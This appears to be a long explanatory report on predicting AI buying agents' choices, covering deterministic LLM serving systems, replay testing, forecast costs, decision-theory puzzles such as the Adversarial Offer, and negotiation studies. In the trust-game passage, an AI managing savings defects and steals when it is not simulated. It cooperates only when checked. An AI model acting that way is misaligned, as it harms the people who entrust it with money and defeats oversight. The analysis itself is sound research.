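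Gond and colleagues' own system, LLM-42, generates text quickly and then checks it. After every 32 or 64 tokens, the model recomputes those tokens in a batch of fixed size, so it always adds numbers in the same order. If the first disagreement in a block of 32 is at the tenth token, the server keeps the first nine, replaces the tenth with the recomputed token, discards the other 22 and continues from there. Only requests that need determinism go through this check. In the case with 11 requests, throughput was 911 tokens per second.

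The advantage shrinks as more requests need checking. Even when every request needed checking, Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one workload. But in *CORUN*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found it slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. They also found that the server discarded 18 percent of its tokens with Qwen3-8B and 45 percent with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They suggest that a small rounding difference can send a token through different parts, which then perform quite different calculations.

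Chu and colleagues' MarginGate system checks only the steps where the logit gap is below a threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B, they had to set the threshold at 4 before every test answer matched the reference. The server then checked 18.6 percent of steps, almost 40 times the share that flipped. With a threshold of 0.5, it checked 4.1 percent of steps, and 97.5 percent of answers matched. For a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, MarginGate had to check half of all steps, which took longer than checking every token with LLM-42.

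MarginGate's threshold comes from tests, so it isn't guaranteed to work for new prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, doubling the largest rounding error in a calibration sample gave a threshold of 1.8, less than half the value that turned out to be necessary.

CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the ordinary fast kernels but controls the batch size. The server processes each prompt separately, but always generates tokens in batches of 256, filling any empty places with dummy entries. Most kernels set the order of addition according to the batch size and treat every position in the batch alike, so a request gets the same result whichever other requests are present. Zhao and colleagues change the few kernels that don't work this way.

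The dummy entries waste little computation on a busy server but a lot on an idle one. With only one active request, CoRun was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode once the fixed batch exceeded 64 places. A predictor who needs only a few replays can avoid all these systems by processing one request at a time on a private server.

*DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster solution. Many fast kernels give the same result in any batch, but results vary because the serving software chooses among these kernels based on the batch. Detent fixes the few values that determine this choice, six for Llama 3.1 70B and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B. It then takes 10 to 20 minutes to find the fastest settings for the expected traffic. Settings tuned for a different kind of traffic made one workload four times slower.

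The table gives the main results for each system. The researchers used different models and machines, so small differences between rows mean little.

| System | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode at its launch in 2025 | Ordinary SGLang | 34% longer on average |
| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang in Detent's tests | The same program's ordinary mode | 1.67 to 10.3 times the latency per token |
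| LLM-42, with one of 11 requests deterministic | Ordinary SGLang | 2% lower throughput |
| MarginGate, with eight requests at a time | Ordinary serving | 9 to 85% longer |
| CoRun | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 15 to 324% higher throughput |
| Detent | Ordinary vLLM and SGLang | 1.04 to 1.17 times the latency per token |

The first row is LMSYS's own figure for the two faster of the three attention programs it tested.

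### Deterministic modes that still vary

In *Vosti* (September 2026), Qin, Du and colleagues tested whether these modes always produce identical logits. They varied the batch and how the server split long prompts. They also compared logits from writing a text with logits from reading it back, and logits computed with and without cached work from earlier requests. They ran 784 comparisons on each set-up.

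With Llama 3.1 8B, both versions of vLLM's batch-invariant mode and one version of SGLang's deterministic mode passed every comparison. The other SGLang version, which used a different attention program, passed all the batch tests but matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between writing and reading. With Gemma 3 4B, all four versions had mismatches in every kind of test. One vLLM version matched in only 193 of 296 batch comparisons.

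One cause is that some attention software chooses how to process Gemma's attention based on the longest text in the batch, so other users' requests still affect the result. Qin and colleagues note that such mismatches aren't necessarily bugs, since the modes may not guarantee this much. A different logit also rarely changes the token. Still, a predictor who has confirmed exact replay with one model needs to test it again with the next.

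Qin and colleagues then built a server, Vosti, and formally proved that these variations cannot change its logits. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode, and it runs on only one processor.

Sampling gives other requests in the batch another way to affect the output. The server has to tie each request's random numbers to that request, not to its place in the batch. When Xin and colleagues tested SGLang's deterministic mode with fixed seeds, the output changed in all 20 cases where another request in the batch used certain other sampling settings. It stayed the same when all requests used plain temperature sampling.

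### A repeatable predictor and an ordinary target

A predictor can make its own server repeatable and still fail to reproduce the buying agent's text. If the agent runs on an ordinary shared server, its text depends on the server's load at that moment. The predictor's server produces the same text every time, which may differ from what the agent writes.

Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again on a busy server, and stopped each answer at 512 tokens. In most of the cases they show, the two answers to a request were identical for hundreds of tokens, and some were identical throughout. After the first difference, the two answers usually matched at almost no later positions.

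Suppose the agent uses greedy decoding and would accept $65 under 80 percent of the loads its server might face. The forecast is right 80 percent of the time if the predictor's one text ends in "accept", but only 20 percent of the time if it ends in "reject", and repeating the run will never reveal the mistake. If the predictor's text is in effect a random draw from the texts the agent might write, the average accuracy is 68 percent, the same as for one independent replay. Five identical runs add no information beyond the first, so they don't improve accuracy the way a majority vote of five independent replays would.

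The best available forecast is the most common decision across several runs that vary in the same way as the target's. If the target uses greedy decoding, the predictor can get this variation by turning off deterministic mode and running the request in batches of different sizes, ideally on the same type of processor and with the same software as the target. If the target samples with an unknown seed, a deterministic server works well as long as the predictor changes the seed for each run.

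A forecaster can predict the target's text exactly only if the target's operator runs a repeatable server and shares its settings. EigenAI's operators record the seed and the sampling settings in a receipt so that others can check the output later. A buyer's owner would have little reason to give a seller the same information before the sale.

### Testing a replay

A predictor should measure how repeatable the decision is before relying on a replay. LMSYS's test suite for SGLang is a useful example. It runs the same prompt in batches of different sizes, mixes short and long prompts, and tries prompts that share a beginning. In 50 trials, one prompt produced 18 different outputs in SGLang's normal mode and one in its deterministic mode. The procedure below adds a comparison of decisions to these tests.

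1. Choose a set of real cases, including some close calls. Save the exact prompt after the template has filled in the date, and replace live tools with recorded results.
2. Run each case alone about ten times with the same seed. If the outputs differ, look for a cause other than the batch, such as an unfixed seed or a tool that is still live.
3. Run each case again in batches of several sizes, with both short and long requests alongside it, and with and without cached work.
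4. For each pair of runs, record whether the decision changed, the position of the first differing token and the logit gap there.
5. Report the share of pairs with different texts and the share with different decisions.

When a replay differs from the original run, the first differing token helps identify the cause. In Cooper and colleagues' comparison of processors, the median logit gap at that token was 0.125 in BF16. If the runs differ at the very first token, or at a token where the gap is much larger, the prompt, weights or settings probably don't match.

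The runs need to be long enough to reach the decision. Zhao and colleagues checked CoRun on 32 prompts for each of three models but stopped after eight tokens, which would miss most of the differences that appear in long answers. A test with few repeats can also miss differences. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) set up the same model ten times and compared two repeat runs with the first run each time. Four of the 20 repeats differed, but all four came from three set-ups, so the other seven looked repeatable. Even if none of 100 independent comparisons shows a changed decision, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent.

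Xin and colleagues found that the two rates can be far apart when they ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through ordinary SGLang with greedy decoding at three levels of load.

| Model | Text changed with the load | Answer changed with the load |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 problems (60%) | 33 problems (2.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 484 problems (37%) | 16 problems (1.2%) |

A single run on this server is enough to learn Qwen's answer to most problems, but the server can't be relied on to reproduce Qwen's exact text. Decisions might change much more often in the same test on offers near a buyer's limit, so the predictor should report those cases separately.

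## What a forecast is worth and when a full run pays

A full run of a frontier model can cost tens of cents, while a forecast from past records costs a small fraction of a cent. The full run pays only if its extra accuracy earns more than the difference in cost. How much the extra accuracy earns depends on what the predictor can do with the forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a sale simple enough to calculate this exactly.

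### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither, and cares only about making the most money on average. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she did not expect the buyer to take, so both boxes contain money if she expected the buyer to take neither. Buyer and seller agree that her predictions are right 75 percent of the time.

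The buyer finds money only when the prediction was wrong, so the seller's average gain per sale, in dollars, is

1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25

Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by the outcome one should expect given that one has chosen it. Choosing box 1 is evidence that the seller predicted that choice, so the box has only a 25 percent chance of containing $3. Buying loses 25 cents on average and refusing loses nothing, so EDT recommends refusing.

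CDT treats the contents as fixed and uses the probabilities the buyer held before choosing. Call these p₀ for a predicted refusal, p₁ for a prediction of box 1 and p₂ for a prediction of box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. The two add up to

2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀

which is at least 1, so at least one box has an even chance or better of containing $3. By this calculation that box is worth at least $1.50 and costs $1, so CDT recommends buying it. After paying, the same buyer takes the purchase as evidence and agrees with the seller that the box is worth only 75 cents.

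Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a version in which the loss is certain. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. A buyer who follows CDT expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so paying 20 cents looks better. The buyer would have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

### How the gain depends on accuracy

Let m be the prize in dollars and p the seller's accuracy. The gain per $1 box is

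1 − (1 − p)m

The argument that CDT recommends buying works for any prize above $2, since an even chance of such a prize is worth more than $1. The seller should therefore choose a prize only just above $2, which brings her gain close to

1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1

| Accuracy p | Gain with a $3 prize | Gain as the prize approaches $2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −$0.35 | $0.10 |
| 0.65 | −$0.05 | $0.30 |
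| 0.75 | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| 0.95 | $0.85 | $0.90 |

The right-hand column is an upper limit. With a prize of $2.01, the buyer may expect to gain only half a cent, so even a slight dislike of risk would stop the sale.

If the boxes cost S dollars each and the prize grows in proportion, the gain is about (2p − 1)S, minus the cost of the forecast. Take two predictors with made-up figures. A cheap one is 65 percent accurate and costs $0.0005 per forecast, and a full run is 95 percent accurate and costs $0.50. Their profits are

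cheap forecast: 0.3S − 0.0005
full run: 0.9S − 0.50

The cheap forecast and the full run earn the same when 0.6S = 0.4995, so the break-even price is about $0.83. If boxes sell for 50 cents, the cheap forecast earns about 15 cents per sale and the full run loses 5 cents. If they sell for $10, the cheap forecast earns about $3.00 and the full run $8.50. In general, the break-even price is the difference in cost divided by twice the difference in accuracy.

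### The same sum with current prices

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's cheapest current model, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $2 and $10, and Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20. OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, the same as Claude Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10, the same as Sonnet. The table below assumes a prompt of 2,000 tokens and a reasoning chain of 8,728 tokens, the Qwen average used earlier.

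The accuracies have to come from other studies. In Niu and colleagues' simulated stock market, a fresh replay was six points more accurate than the imitation model before the target wrote its analysis.

Shapira and colleagues report AUCs of 0.83 in bargaining and 0.85 in negotiation, which cannot go straight into the formula. If the predictor's scores for accepted and rejected offers follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of A corresponds to an accuracy of

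Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) / √2)

on a set with equal numbers of both. (Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.) This gives about 0.75 for bargaining and 0.77 for negotiation. The accuracy of a full run on these agents is unknown. If it were 0.95, the full run would have an advantage of about 20 points in bargaining.

| Target model | Cost of one full run | Break-even price, 6-point advantage | Break-even price, 20-point advantage |
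|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.37 | $3.04 | $0.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.18 | $1.52 | $0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.09 | $0.76 | $0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.005 | $0.04 | $0.01 |

The table treats the cheap forecast as free and combines accuracies from one set of models with the prices of another, so it gives only a rough idea of the stakes. On these figures, a full run of the most expensive models pays in any sale worth more than a few dollars, and a full run of Haiku pays in almost any sale. The break-even prices depend heavily on how long the model reasons. If Fable reasoned for 500 tokens, a full run would cost under 4 cents and the break-even prices would fall to about 30 and 9 cents.

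The price also depends on the seller's deadline. Anthropic takes 50 percent off requests that can wait for batch processing and charges double for a faster mode of Fable. A forecast during a live negotiation may need the faster mode, which would raise its cost to about 73 cents. A server that guarantees repeatable output adds overhead.

Longer agent runs cost more to replay. Anthropic's example of an hour-long coding session with Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens and costs 58 cents, including 8 cents for running time. Each web search would add a cent plus the cost of the tokens it returns. At 58 cents, the break-even prices are $4.83 for a six-point advantage and $1.45 for a 20-point one.

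Repeated runs are harder to justify. If a target randomly chooses one box 80 percent of the time, a single replay predicts its choice with 68 percent accuracy, and the majority of five replays with about 77 percent. Five replays of Fable cost about $1.77, even with the discount for rereading the same prompt, so the extra four pay for themselves only when a box costs more than about $8. A base-rate forecast from good records is more accurate than either and costs almost nothing.

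### Spreading the cost of training

A predictor that needs training has a fixed cost F as well as a running cost v. Over N forecasts, it costs

F/N + v

per forecast. Suppose a seller collects 500 full runs of Fable and fine-tunes a smaller model to imitate its choices. The runs cost about $183. OpenAI charges $25 per million tokens to train GPT-4.1, so one pass over the 500 prompts adds another $25. That service is closed to new users and the model is on its way out, so the price is only a guide. But it shows that collecting the examples can cost far more than the training itself.

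Each forecast by the imitation model, a tuned GPT-4.1, costs about 0.6 cents to run. With fixed costs included, the average is 42 cents per forecast over 500 forecasts, which is more than a full run costs, and 2.7 cents over 10,000. The imitation model becomes cheaper than running the target each time after about 580 forecasts, counting only those the seller makes before the target changes.

A seller can also spread the cost of a full run across many copies of an agent. If 1,000 copies receive the same prompt and the server always returns the same output for the same prompt, one 37-cent run predicts what all of them will do. With sampling, each copy would make a separate random draw, so a single run could be wrong about many of them.

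### The value of a forecast in an ordinary sale

The seller of the folding bike has no trick boxes, only a price to choose. The general measure of what a forecast adds is the value of information. Kovařík and colleagues define it for a player who can simulate another as

Σ π(b) max u(a, b) − max Σ π(b) u(a, b)

Here b is the target's action, π(b) its probability, a the simulator's action and u the simulator's payoff. The sums run over the target's actions and the maxima over the simulator's. In the first term, the simulator sees b before choosing a, while in the second it has to choose one action for all values of b.

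Suppose the bike is worth $50 to the seller. The buying agent's limit is $70 with probability 0.6 and $65 with probability 0.4, and it leaves if the seller asks for more than its limit. Asking $65 always earns $15, while asking $70 earns $20 with probability 0.6, or $12 on average, so without a forecast the seller should ask $65. With a perfect forecast, she would ask the limit and earn 0.6 × $20 + 0.4 × $15 = $18 on average, so the forecast is worth $3.

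An imperfect forecast is worth less. If it identifies each limit correctly with probability p, a seller who always follows it earns 9 + 9p dollars on average. That is more than the sure $15 only when p is above two-thirds.

| Accuracy | Best use of the forecast | Average gain from the sale | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Ignore it and ask $65 | $15.00 | $0 |
| 0.75 | Ask the predicted limit | $15.75 | $0.75 |
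| 0.95 | Ask the predicted limit | $17.55 | $2.55 |
| 1 | Ask the predicted limit | $18.00 | $3.00 |

A full run of Fable with 95 percent accuracy would be worth $2.18 to the seller after subtracting its 37-cent cost. A nearly free forecast with 75 percent accuracy would be worth 75 cents. The 65 percent forecast is worthless to her even if it is free, because it would never justify changing her price. In the Adversarial Offer, a forecast with 65 percent accuracy earned up to 30 cents per dollar.

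### When the target expects a simulation

The bike example assumes that the buyer's limit doesn't depend on whether the seller can forecast it. Kovařík and colleagues study what happens when the target's owner anticipates the simulation. In their trust game, Alice can let an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 savings. The table gives payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

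| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice walks out because Bobble would steal the money if she trusted it. Bobble then shares part of the AI's code, so Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do.

If Alice always simulated Bobble, it would always cooperate, and she could save the $7,000 by trusting it blindly. But if she always trusted it blindly, it would defect. The game has an equilibrium in which both players vary their choices, meaning that neither would gain by changing strategy alone. In this equilibrium, Alice simulates five times out of six and trusts Bobble blindly otherwise, and Bobble defects 7 percent of the time.

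One can check this from both sides. By cooperating, Bobble always earns 25. By defecting, it earns 150 on the one occasion in six when Alice doesn't look, which also averages 25. If Alice trusts blindly, she earns

0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25

If she knows what the AI will do, she avoids the loss and earns 0.93 × 25 = 23.25 before paying for the simulation. The value of information is therefore 23.25 − 16.25 = 7, which equals the cost of the simulation.

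This equality holds whenever a player simulates only some of the time. Alice would always simulate if the information were worth more than it cost, and never if it were worth less. In equilibrium, simulating therefore earns her no more than blind trust, but she still gains $16,250 compared with walking out, because the chance of a simulation keeps Bobble mostly honest.

Up to $20,000, the cost of the simulation changes how often Bobble defects but not how often Alice simulates. At a cost of c thousand dollars, Bobble defects c percent of the time and Alice earns 25 − 1.25c thousand dollars. If the cost fell to $1,000, Bobble would defect only 1 percent of the time. Above $20,000, Alice would not simulate at all. Cheap simulation doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the game still has an equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks out without simulating.

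Bobble wanted Alice to be able to simulate its AI, but someone whose AI agent is haggling over a bike may not want the seller to simulate it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when one player's gain is the other's loss, the option to simulate can benefit only the simulator. The agent's owner then has a reason to hide its prompt and make its decisions harder to forecast.

### When the simulation is not perfect

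The trust game assumes that the simulation reveals exactly what the AI will do, and that the AI cannot react to being simulated. A full run of a language model may violate both assumptions. Suppose the simulation were right only 95 percent of the time and Bobble still defected 7 percent of the time. By following the simulation, Alice would earn about $21,740 before paying for it. That is $5,490 more than she would earn without it, but the simulation costs $7,000. She would stop simulating, and Bobble would have to defect more often before the simulation was worth its price again.

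Randomness causes a deeper problem, because a simulation can reveal the probabilities of the target's actions without revealing the action itself. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) examines this case. Similarly, someone who runs a sampling model many times without knowing its seed can estimate the probabilities but not determine which action the model will take.

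In one version of the trust game, cooperation earns both players $20,000, and defection costs Alice $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate Bob's robot before deciding whether to trust it. If the robot always cooperates, Bob will be tempted to replace it with one that defects 1 percent of the time, since Alice would still trust it. He can lower the cooperation rate to 85 percent before her expected gain from trusting the robot falls to the $2,000 she paid. But she can't recover that fee once she has paid it, so he can go down to 83.3 percent, where trusting the robot earns her nothing on average. Alice foresees this and doesn't pay for the simulation, so in the only equilibrium she refuses to play.

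The simulation becomes useful again if Alice can also partly trust the robot, for a smaller profit and a smaller possible loss. Bob then has to keep the cooperation rate at about 88 percent, because below that Alice would switch to partial trust and Bob would earn less. If the simulation costs little enough, both players profit.

The paper also proves that this kind of simulation doesn't help in any game where the target can see the simulator's move before acting. A buying agent sees the price before deciding, so a sale at a single stated price seems to be such a game. The result applies if the buyer's owner designed the agent with the simulation in mind, but a seller facing an agent with fixed habits can still profit from knowing its acceptance rate.

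### Predictable buyers and profitable ones

A seller can profit from the Adversarial Offer using only the base-rate forecast. If an agent takes box 1 in 80 percent of its purchases, a seller who always puts the money in box 2 is right 80 percent of the time and earns up to 60 cents per dollar. Language models do have such habits, like favouring an option because of its position in a list. But a buyer who noticed the habit and followed CDT would expect the money to be in box 2 and buy that box instead.

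In the bike sale, the seller's price already reflects how often the buyer accepts, so another base-rate forecast adds nothing. She needs information about the particular buyer or offer.

At the other extreme, a seller can predict a buyer perfectly and earn nothing. If she correctly predicts that a buyer who follows EDT will refuse both boxes, she takes her money back and has still paid for the forecast. When only a share r of agents buy, her average profit per agent is

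r(2p − 1)S − c

where c is the cost of the forecast. With a full run of Fable at 95 percent accuracy, she breaks even at a price of 41 cents if everyone buys, but $4.06 if only one agent in ten does. She could reduce the waste by using a cheap forecast to find likely buyers and running only those in full.

The seller also earns less when the agent chooses at random. If the agent takes box 1 with probability 0.6, she can earn at most 20 cents per dollar with any forecast. If she forecasts by replaying the agent once, she is right 52 percent of the time and earns about 4 cents. If the agent flips a fair coin, she is right half the time and loses money on any prize above $2. With the original $3 prize, the buyer would gain 50 cents per purchase on average.

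The buyer can also stop buying after a few empty boxes, or its owner can add a rule against offers of this kind. The calculation for a single sale doesn't include these responses, so a seller shouldn't multiply its result by thousands of sales to the same agent.

### Can an agent that follows CDT avoid prediction?

The seller needs only slightly better than chance accuracy to profit, which is how Oesterheld and Conitzer answer the objection that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough. If the agent always buys one of the two boxes, she can predict which one half the time by guessing. With accuracy of 1/2 + ε, she profits from any prize between $2 and 2/(1 − 2ε) dollars. At 55 percent accuracy, she can offer up to $2.22.

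People remain predictable even when it puts them at a disadvantage. A rock-paper-scissors program on one website forecasts its opponent's next move from past moves. By October 2020, it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 percent more often than it lost.

The buyer could toss a coin that the seller cannot predict. But under CDT, a coin toss is never strictly better than choosing the better box, so CDT permits one only when the two boxes look equally good. Even then, a CDT agent may break the tie in a fixed way, such as by alphabetical order. Putting an extra cent in one box may remove the tie. The seller could also empty both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so CDT would recommend choosing without it.

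A language model's closest equivalent to flipping a coin is sampling, and the model's operator decides whether to use it. A model that reasons by causal decision theory (CDT) and runs with greedy decoding can't randomise its choice unless it can call a tool that provides randomness. With sampling on, its choice may be hard to predict even though the model never decided to randomise.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, defends a version of CDT in which the buyer should choose an option only if it has the highest expected value given the buyer's beliefs at the moment of choice. Leaning towards either box makes the other look better, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how the indecision ends, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than someone who follows EDT. If she can foresee it, the problem has no stable solution. In that case,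 Schwarz finds refusing intuitively better than buying, but would also understand the view that rationality gives no answer.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest another modification, in which the buyer considers several sets of probabilities, including one where box 1 is probably empty and one where box 2 is, and judges each option by its worst case. If each box has less than a one-third chance of containing $3 in its worst case, both purchases look like losses and the buyer refuses. The Adversarial Offer is therefore a problem for standard CDT, but a programmer could build an agent that keeps much of CDT and declines the boxes.

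### How the method of prediction affects the argument

The best-known case of a predictor in decision theory is Newcomb's problem. A closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the participant to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box contains $1,000. CDT recommends taking both boxes, since the contents are already fixed. EDT recommends taking only the closed one if

1,000,000p > 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000

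which holds for any accuracy p above 50.05 percent.

Neal quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who called a version of Newcomb's problem with a 90 percent accurate predictor science-fictional. Neal considers moderately accurate predictors realistic and argues that taking both boxes is right against them. If the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts, the participant cannot tell whether they are the original or the simulation. A simulated participant's choice causes the closed box to be full or empty, so Neal concludes that even causal decision theory (CDT) then recommends taking only that box.

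His argument is about people and assumes that a simulated person would be conscious. If similar reasoning applies to software agents, it matters whether the seller predicts the agent's choice by running it in full. In a full run, the agent reads the same prompt as in the real sale. In the Adversarial Offer, refusing during such a rehearsal would put money in both boxes, so an agent that suspects it is in one has a causal reason to refuse. It has no such reason if the seller uses only a record of past choices. The simple argument that CDT recommends buying may therefore work better when the predictor doesn't run the agent in full.

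### Would current models buy a box?

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence. They had nine models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 percent. They collected ten answers for each level of similarity. Someone who follows causal decision theory (CDT) should defect even against a very similar player, because defecting doesn't cause the other to defect. Someone who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) should cooperate if the other player is similar enough, because cooperating is then evidence that the other player will too.

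Six of the models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent. They reached full cooperation at similarity scores between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score and tended to reason that it had no control over the other player's decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent similarity, in 70 percent of its answers, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o chose almost at random at every score.

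Reasoning like GPT-5.4 mini's would lead a buyer to take a box, while the six models that responded to similarity might see a purchase as evidence that the box is empty. Kundu and colleagues also cite evaluations in which more capable models expressed views more favourable to EDT, so willing buyers might become rarer. But a model can reason differently about a seller than about a similar player, or refuse because the offer looks like a scam. Testing this directly with a hundred full runs of GPT-6.2 Sol would cost about $9 at the chain length assumed above.

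### Using information in a negotiation

In the Adversarial Offer, the seller follows a fixed rule for filling the boxes. In an open negotiation, she or her agent has to work out how to use what she knows. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. A buyer and a seller, both running on Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery date and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked summary of what mattered to the other side. The study ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement.

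The informed agents often identified the other side's priorities early in their reasoning, but when only the seller had the summary, the seller's result declined and the buyer's improved strongly. The seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without demanding enough in return. When both sides had the summary, their combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where each agent's ideal outcome counts as 1.

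The first price either agent named was much more closely related to the final agreement than the agents' actual priorities were. Cosentino and colleagues then required the agents to state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

These agents had information about preferences, which is different from a forecast that the buyer will accept $65. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a negotiating model will earn more if it is given a forecast. The seller of the bike could instead use a simple rule outside the model, such as asking the price that maximizes profit times the forecast probability of acceptance. She would need well-calibrated probabilities, because an overly optimistic forecast could lead her to ask $70 and lose a buyer who would have paid $65.
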